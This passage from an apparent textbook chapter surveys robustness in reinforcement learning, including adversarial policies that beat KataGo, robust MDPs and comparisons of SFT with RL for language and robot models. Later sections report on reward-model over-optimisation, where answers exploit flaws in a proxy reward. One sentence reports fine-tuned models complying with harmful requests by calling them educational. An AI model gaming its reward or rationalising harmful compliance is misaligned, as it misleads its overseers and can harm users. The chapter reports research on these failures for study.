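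As in other POMDPs, memory helps because the agent does not know the true state, and randomness can help too. Suppose two states require opposite moves and the adversary can make each look like the other. A policy that always picks the right move for the state it observes will then be wrong every time, whereas one that chooses between the two moves at random will be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that there may be no single best policy among those without memory, because protecting the agent in one state can leave it worse off in another.

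An agent's network is sensitive to small input changes, a weakness inherited from machine learning. Its policy also relies on knowing the true state, which is a shared difficulty because any system that makes decisions in sequence could have it.

### Adapting defences from classifiers

A common defence for classifiers is *adversarial training*, which alters the training images with an attack and keeps the correct labels. Early work on agents copied this by attacking the agents' observations during training. The table shows how poorly this worked when Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked half of the training steps. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack.

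| Task | Ordinary training | Training under attack | Training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 21, −21 | 10, −21 | 21, 21 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308, 56 | 1,126, 9 | 1,245, 1,006 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168, 733 | 174, 42 | 3,523, 1,403 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271, 884 | 234, 98 | 6,624, 6,074 |

Agents trained under attack often did badly even when nobody attacked them afterwards. A classifier trained on attacked images is still given the right labels, but an agent has to discover good actions for itself. If the attack keeps it from playing well, it gathers little experience of good play to learn from.

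The last column comes from a different defence, based on a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved. A policy's loss under the worst adversary is at most

$$\alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

where D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. An agent whose action probabilities barely respond to permitted changes therefore can't lose much. The number itself is of little practical use. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800 while returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 0.005.

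It does suggest what to train for, however. At each visited state, the method searches for the permitted change that most alters the policy's output, and penalises the size of the difference in output. DrAC adds a similar penalty for recoloured screens, but doesn't search for the worst recolouring. Classifier defences also use penalties like this, but here the agent's own output on the true state replaces the correct label, and the rewards still determine what that output should be.

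Zhang and colleagues also compared their results with work by Fischer and colleagues, who kept a classifier defence largely intact by separating it from reinforcement learning. Fischer's group used a DQN agent's chosen actions as labels and trained a second network to imitate them robustly. Under attack, the second network scored 18 in Pong and 32.5 out of about 34 in Freeway. The attack was weaker than the one in the table, and in BankHeist the second network scored only 239 even without an attack. But the Pong and Freeway results are good evidence that the classifier defence fails more because the network has to learn actions while under attack than because it chooses them.

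Penalising the network's sensitivity does not teach the policy to cope with false information, so in the 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the agent and training an adversary, and gave the agent a memory.

| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
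| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Combining memory with training against the adversary did best under attack, as one would expect if there are two separate weaknesses. Memory alone did not help in these two tasks. Adversarial training can therefore work for agents, but it required a stronger adversary and a policy that could use its history.

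### Opponents who play within the rules

An attacker usually cannot edit what an agent sees. For example, a pedestrian cannot change individual pixels in a car's camera image, but can step into the road. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent could defeat an agent using only ordinary moves.

Researchers took simulated robots that others had trained by *self-play*, against versions of each other. When one robot's policy is frozen, playing against it becomes a single-player problem, so PPO can train an opponent to beat it. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the original blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, although it never stood up and had trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner.

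The new blocker won by influencing what the runner observed. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fail. Training the runner against the new blocker protected it from that blocker, but the experimenters could then train another that beat it, this time by physically getting in the way.

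These robots were not especially skilled, so better agents might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, its network guides a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures the size of the search. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

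Wang and colleagues trained adversaries with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The first led KataGo to pass too early, which a simple rule prevented. The second led it to form a large group of stones in a loop, then captured the group, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million visits per move. It otherwise played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

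KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such loops. This worked against the original adversary, which lost 94 per cent of games to a May 2023 network playing without search, as the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against later networks and tested two further defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch on its own games. The table includes a result with more search from *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary.

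| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97 |
| Loop positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65 |
| Loop positions (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27 |
| Loop positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences made attacks harder and increased the compute they needed, but none stopped them. All the adversaries in the table used loops, with variations that looked minor to people. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

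### Self-play, the network or the worst case

The success of these attacks was surprising partly because self-play looks like a form of adversarial training. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, let u(π, σ) be the expected result for policy π against opponent σ, and let v be the result when both play perfectly. The *exploitability* of π is

$$e(\pi) = v - \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

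In rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing at random has an exploitability of 0 and always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to policies with zero exploitability. Real self-play falls short of this, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely cause of the weakness. A program that plays only itself faces opponents that misjudge the same positions, so it may rarely explore them.

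Training against opponents seems to make policies harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exploitability by freezing a policy and training an attacker against it. It found that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player games.

The network's design also seemed a plausible cause. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and *ResTNet* (2024) points out that judging these loops requires a view of much of the board. But the transformer, which doesn't have this limitation, also lost to loops. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable. This leaves open whether deep networks in general are part of the problem. One way to find out would be to train the same network on human games by supervised learning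 and see whether it also misjudges loops.

Some policies trained by self-play are brittle even without a neural network. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents on small games, including simplified poker, and let an adversary remove some of their legal actions. Agents that stored values in a table and agents with neural networks were both vulnerable, and further training did not restore their performance. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over removing actions at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Removing actions is a different kind of attack from an opponent's play in Go, so this shows only that some such weaknesses can arise without a network.

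KataGo's training also makes bootstrapping an unlikely main cause. Its network learns to predict who actually won each game, not its own later predictions. (It does learn its moves from a search that relies on those predictions.)

Agents and classifiers both have to perform well in the worst case to be robust. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which defences for classifiers stop known attacks, then somebody designs a new attack that gets past them. The Go experiments followed the same pattern. An attacker needs to find only one weakness. But the need to perform well in the worst case does not explain why the weaknesses in Go were so easy to find, or why a program that had trained on many loops failed on slightly different ones.

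That last failure resembles overfitting to a few levels, with adversaries in place of levels. The nine-round defence used only nine adversaries, and its final network had learned to beat all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also suggest methods that train a varied population of opponents or aim directly for low exploitability.

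### Changed dynamics

A robot with accurate sensors and no opponents can still fail because its environment responds differently from the simulator. The *robust MDP*, the worst-case problem from the first section, represents this with an *uncertainty set* 𝒯 of possible transition functions. Its solution is the policy with the highest worst-case return over 𝒯.

In a state-adversarial MDP, the agent has false information about a world that behaves normally. Here its information is accurate, but the world behaves differently. If the worst transitions can be chosen separately for every state and action, the best policy satisfies

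$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

This makes the problem easier to solve but more pessimistic. The floor can be slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide, even if no real floor is like that.

Supervised learning has a close counterpart in *distributionally robust* learning, which minimises the loss under the worst data distribution in a set 𝒬:

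$$\min_f \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

For example, 𝒬 might include distributions with more night-time photographs than the training data. Requiring good worst-case performance is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning. But a classifier's answer does not affect which photograph comes next, whereas in reinforcement learning changed dynamics alter every later state. By the Simulation Lemma from the previous section, a difference of 0.01 in the transitions at each step can change the return by up to 0.2 over 20 steps.

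Robotics more often uses *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many simulators with randomly chosen friction, masses or appearances, and maximises the average return. Kirk and colleagues treat transfer from simulation to reality as one example of the problem of generalisation, and worst-case training as a narrower problem within it.

The two objectives can lead to different policies. Suppose a robot can take a long route that always earns 0.6, or a short one across three slippery tiles that earns 1 if it doesn't slip and 0 if it does. If the chance of slipping on each tile is p, the short route's expected reward is (1 − p)³. When p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.3, this expected reward is 0.63 on average and 0.34 in the worst case, so domain randomisation favours the short route and the robust MDP favours the long one. If p can't exceed 0.1, the worst case rises to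 0.73 and both favour the short route. Whether a robust policy is sensible therefore depends on the uncertainty set the designer chooses.

Solving for the worst case is also difficult at scale. Gleave and colleagues describe formal worst-case methods as practical only in simple environments where the disturbances have few dimensions. A compromise is to train an opponent that disturbs the robot while it learns. According to Zhang and colleagues (2020), Pinto and colleagues found that this improved performance and robustness to changes in mass and friction.

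Green and colleagues trained a drone-racing policy in a simulator that randomly varied the tracks but not the physics, and this was enough for it to fly a real drone around new tracks. The policy still failed on some unseen tracks in simulation. An objective that averages performance across tracks allows such failures, whereas a worst-case objective would not.

### Whether robustness costs performance

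A classifier that stops using non-robust features may make fewer mistakes under attack but more on ordinary images, because those features helped it classify them. Agents sometimes face the same trade-off. In HalfCheetah, the penalty on the network's sensitivity almost halved the agent's score when it was not under attack. In Hopper, the strongest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced that score to about 1,400, less than half the score of ordinary PPO.

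But the loss in score depends on the method and the task. Adding a learned adversary and memory recovered most of the loss in HalfCheetah and made the agent more robust. In Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and is hard to learn, the penalty raised the score without any attack by about a quarter, perhaps because it also acted as ordinary regularisation. These scores come from the tasks the agents trained on, and there is less evidence about new levels. However, distillation made Atari agents less sensitive to noise and improved results on unseen levels in some Procgen games.

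An agent can also give up information in exchange for robustness. The adversarial blocker almost never beat the runner that could not see its opponent, but that runner lost 78 per cent of games against the normal blocker, compared with 47 per cent when it could see. Green and colleagues' drone similarly gave up some speed for versatility.

In Go, Tseng and colleagues argue that there is no fundamental trade-off between general strength and robustness, because perfect play would be impossible to exploit. A program with limited training still has to divide that training between the two. The nine-round defence used 18 per cent of its training games to play the latest adversary, and Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept some loss of general strength for greater robustness.

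## Language and robot models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned a single game or task. Developers of language models, and increasingly of robots, start with a network already trained on a huge collection of text, images or demonstrations. They can then adapt it by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the network on example answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for generating good answers itself. Both methods can start from the same weights, so researchers can compare them more directly than in games.

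In Procgen, cloning generalised better than offline reinforcement learning when both used the same recordings. In the first comparisons with pretrained models, by contrast, reinforcement learning improved results on altered tasks, while SFT often harmed them. But the methods in these comparisons differed in data as well as in algorithm, because the models gathered their own data during reinforcement learning and copied someone else's examples during SFT.

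### Rewards that a program can check

For a maths problem x, SFT gives the model a written solution y* and makes that solution more likely by minimising −log π(y*|x). In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several solutions of its own. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the developers need the correct answer but not a worked solution.

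Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that does without a value function. It compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If the solutions earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The rewards come from finished solutions, so there is no bootstrapping.

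### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

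Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input. They trained it on cards from black suits and tested it on red ones, and trained it to navigate in New York and tested it in other cities. The table gives results on the altered tasks, as the percentage of correct steps for navigation with relative directions and as success rates for the others.

| Altered task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
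|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game in pictures, new card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation in pictures, relative directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game in pictures, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation in pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it. With new card values, however, reinforcement learning gained only three or four points, and much of the difference between the two methods comes from SFT's losses.

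Reinforcement learning depended on the SFT that the starting model had already received. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Llama model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers, and the checking program could not extract a formula from them, so the model had no useful rewards to learn from. They note that the need for SFT depends on the model, since DeepSeek's developers had found it unnecessary with theirs. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule once the model had overfitted to the training rule.

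The model could also try again after the checker rejected an answer. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new card values by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.99 with ten. So part of what carried over to the new rule may have been skill at using feedback, which an agent also needs in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game.

### Robots that learn from their own mistakes

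The same comparison is possible with *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, OpenVLA, to pick up objects in a simulator and put them where the instruction said. For SFT they used demonstrations from a motion-planning program, and performance stopped improving at about 16,000 of them. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, with small rewards for grasping the right object and a larger one for placing it.

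Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment. They give the original success rates under altered conditions as about 0.75 for reinforcement learning and 0.55 for SFT. Their own results were 0.77 and 0.62:

| Test conditions | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| New positions, or an object that moves during the task | 0.46 | 0.82 |
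| New objects, containers or wordings | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| New tables, textures or visual noise | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The gap shrank because SFT did better the second time, although Poyarkov and colleagues used only 2,000 demonstrations and an eighth as many training steps. Stopping early may have prevented overfitting, but Poyarkov and colleagues also removed very small movements from the demonstrations, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. At least some of the original gap came from a weak SFT baseline.

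Reinforcement learning's remaining advantage is largest where compounding errors matter most. The motion planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps, so when the SFT robot missed an object, it carried on as if it were holding it. The robot trained by reinforcement learning had made such mistakes in training and learned to recover from them. Its training also covered a wider range of positions and angles. DAgger gets the same benefit by asking an expert what to do in the states that the learner itself reaches.

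The two methods performed almost equally with new tables and textures. Moving the arm doesn't change how the table looks, so a robot that gathers its own data gets no extra experience of different tables or textures. These conditions are unreachable, in the sense that Weltevrede and colleagues used for games.

Reinforcement learning also leaves some failures uncorrected. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a robot model trained by imitation was trained further with PPO, which rewarded success on the training instructions and scenes. This changed its scores by at most four points on tests that swapped or changed the task. A policy that ignores part of an instruction can still earn full reward if that part never matters in training.

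### Staying close to the original model

One explanation for these results is that reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on maths, science questions and using software tools, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability than SFT models that did about as well on the new task. A robot model showed the same pattern.

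Many tasks have several correct answers, and a short calculation shows why the choice among them matters. Suppose that a network sees a handwritten 4 and may name any even digit. At first it gives the even digits a total probability of 0.5, of which "8" has 0.05. One way to make it always correct is to remove the odd digits and double the probability of each even one. If P is the original probability of a correct answer, the KL divergence of the new policy q from the original policy π₀ is

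$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi_0(y)}{P}\,\log\frac{1}{P} = -\log P$$

which is 0.69 here. Training on examples that always say "8" would also make the network correct, but the divergence would be −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the correct policy closest to the original.

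They tested the idea on a small network that had learned both digits and pictures of clothing. After further training on odd and even digits alone, the divergence from the original network explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much it had forgotten about clothing, whichever method they used. In language models the figure was 71 per cent. (These figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original policy to the new one. The direction in the formula predicted forgetting almost as well.)

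Two further tests suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers, which amounted to SFT on the model's own correct answers, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the digit task, SFT did better than reinforcement learning when it was trained on labels that Shenfeld and colleagues had calculated to require the smallest change.

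Their experiments measure what a model forgets, not how well it handles a new kind of problem. Forgetting could still explain part of the card game result, because before training the model could already follow a rule stated in the prompt.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference inside the networks using a *sparse crosscoder*, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models using one common set of features. After training on maths, SFT models had gained many new features and lost some old ones, while models trained by reinforcement learning had gained few and kept most of the old ones. On a test of common-sense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 per cent before training, 76.1 after reinforcement learning and 30.1 after SFT.

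Shi and colleagues then selected questions that the reinforcement learning model got right and the original got wrong, and looked for features more active in the reinforcement learning model. Across five sets of questions, 50 such features recurred in one pair of models and 16 in another. Switching them off made the smaller reinforcement learning model fail on 46 per cent of the selected questions in one set. Amplifying them in the original 7-billion-parameter model let it correctly answer 56 per cent of the selected questions in another set.

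The features clearly affect the answers, but the way the questions were selected exaggerates the effect. Initially, one model answered every selected question correctly and the other answered every one incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. The SFT models also copied a teacher's reasoning while the others learned from their own, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of the data source.

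### Better examples for supervised fine-tuning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked why SFT fails when the rules change. They used a version of the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt renamed them, using numbers or random symbols for example, and success after SFT fell to zero.

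They then gave a model the new command names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93 per cent of the puzzles. SFT had therefore taught it to play, but also to ignore the part of the prompt that defined the commands, because that part had never varied. The coin's fixed position in CoinRun caused the same kind of error, and the same remedy worked in both cases, which was to vary in training what had been fixed. Lin and colleagues did this by replacing the commands with different random words in every training example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the examples. The table gives success rates in Sokoban for a Qwen model.

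| Training | Original commands | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| SFT, varied commands and reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Varied commands solved the problem of new names, and worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. Penalising movement away from the original model also helped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with new names, but less than varied commands did. This suggests that staying close to the original model only partly substitutes for data that show what matters.

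It is less clear that SFT beat reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs in Sokoban were weak, and a Llama model solved only 43 per cent of its training puzzles. In the five-card game, Llama still scored higher with reinforcement learning (0.37) than with the best SFT (0.23). The worked reasoning came from another model, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

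Some reported failures of SFT may also come from stopping training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had improved little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, and on programming problems from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent. Both final scores were well above the original model's.

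Training on lower-quality maths solutions cut the programming score to 20.4 per cent, whereas long worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 43.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training carries over to other subjects through habits such as checking a result and abandoning a failed approach. Smaller models gained little and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning more than its substance. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

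More training does not always improve generalisation. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. In one set of runs, accuracy on familiar molecular pathways rose from about 0.68 after one pass to 0.90 after 16. Accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell back to 0.68 after 32. Reinforcement learning from a good supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model then raised accuracy on unfamiliar DNA pathways by about 0.05.

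These results are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues. The biology models were much smaller, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the main experiments, and an unfamiliar pathway may involve new mechanisms that general reasoning habits don't provide. The best number of passes depends on the model and the test, so a fixed number is a poor basis for judging SFT.

### Giving both methods the same amount of data

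Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly compared the data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with reinforcement learning. Its average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on general reasoning outside maths.

They then trained the original model by SFT on solutions from two sources, the model they had just trained by reinforcement learning and a larger Qwen model. With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched reinforcement learning in maths but did worse on general reasoning. However, reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem, right and wrong. Hou and colleagues increased the SFT data in stages:

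| Solutions used for SFT | Number | General reasoning compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct solutions as RL had used | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many solutions in total, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same total, 90 per cent from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from the larger one | About 138,000 | Better |

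Copying wrong solutions helped, perhaps because many of them contain correct steps. Hou and colleagues also used a language model to label the methods in each solution, and found 138. Most were rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more non-mathematical questions with them.

So in this experiment most of the difference in generalisation came from the data, and ordinary SFT could match reinforcement learning once it had enough suitable examples. But 90 per cent of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. As with distillation in games, the solutions were still discovered through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows only that the last step of training a model that generalises need not use rewards, not that SFT could do without reinforcement learning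 altogether.

The algorithm seems to matter more in one study of robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let a pretrained robot model practise picking up objects in simulated homes. One method was SFT on the robot's own successful attempts. The other methods also trained a *critic*, a value function that scores possible actions, and used it either to choose the best of 32 proposed actions or to train the policy towards high-scoring actions.

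All the methods gathered their own data, but those with a critic generalised much better. After practice on many tasks, the best of them raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 with new objects. Using the critic to choose among 32 actions improved results on new objects even though the policy never changed, so the critic must have learned something that applied beyond the training objects. Because a better policy collects better data, the methods learned from different recordings, which may account for part of the gap.

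### Optimising an imperfect reward

A program can check a sum, but it can't check qualities such as helpfulness. To train a language model for these qualities, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, further training can eventually raise the score while making the answers worse. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct.

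*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured the effect without needing a huge number of human judgements. A "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled the data for a second, proxy model. The experimenters then optimised answers for the proxy and checked what the gold model thought of them. With reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the curve

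$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score rises to 1.36 at d ≈ 2.7, then falls, and is back at zero by d ≈ 7.4.

Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, while the model's weights do not change. The relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

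Selection alone can do this. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy scores them correctly. The remaining answer is worthless, but it exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a flawed answer is among them | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
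| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Choosing from more answers helps at first because some are better, but eventually hurts because some score well only through a flaw in the reward. Overestimation in Q-learning has a similar origin.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve above fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers, which these methods often exploit, did not remove the problem.

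Over-optimisation is therefore a shared difficulty, caused by optimising hard against an imperfect measure, but reinforcement learning can make it worse by moving the model further from its original distribution. Choosing the best of n answers shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers, while reinforcement learning can keep shifting it for as long as training lasts. Developers often limit this shift by penalising divergence from the original model.

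More human judgements should make the reward model harder to exploit, but nobody has a reliable formula for how many judgements are needed for a given amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law. Checkable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a program that checks only the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

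### Old difficulties in longer tasks

Pretraining makes exploration much easier. Random moves open the 20-move combination lock about once in a million attempts. If a pretrained model already gets each move right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 12 per cent of attempts (0.9²⁰), and about two in three groups of eight attempts will contain a success. But at the same accuracy, a task with 200 moves would succeed less than once in a billion attempts, so the model would again almost never find a first reward unless there were rewards along the way or mistakes could be corrected.

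Even short tasks can have this problem if the model's initial performance is too low, as Chu and colleagues' failed runs show. Lin and colleagues also had to begin with brief SFT because their models rarely earned rewards without it. In Liu and colleagues' robot experiments, 140 demonstrations before reinforcement learning roughly halved the practice needed, although the robot eventually did about as well without them.

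Value functions are also used again in longer tasks. GRPO does not need one when a model answers a single question. But a robot's early movements change everything it sees later, and one score for the whole attempt gives little information about which movement caused a failure. Liu and colleagues found that PPO, which has a value function, consistently did better than GRPO at moving objects.

It is again unclear how best to train the value function. Korniak and colleagues got their most consistent gains from bootstrapped targets and ordinary regression. Classification, which had stabilised value learning in Atari games, worked poorly when one critic had to learn several robot tasks. Korniak and colleagues suspect that the tasks' returns differed too much.

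Korniak and colleagues also found overfitting to a small number of environments. After practice on a single task, the robot was better at that task but worse with unfamiliar objects than before. As they increased the number of tasks to 144, the methods with a critic stopped forgetting and began to generalise. The kind of variety also mattered. Practice with many objects helped with both new objects and new scenes, while practice with one object in many scenes hardly helped with new objects.

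Pretraining had given the robot a good start on all of these tasks, with an average success rate of about 30 per cent, but the robot still needed varied practice. A language model using software tools on a long task is in a similar position, because its earlier actions determine what it faces later. The robot results suggest that such a model would also need practice on many different tasks, and a way to tell which of its many actions deserved the reward.
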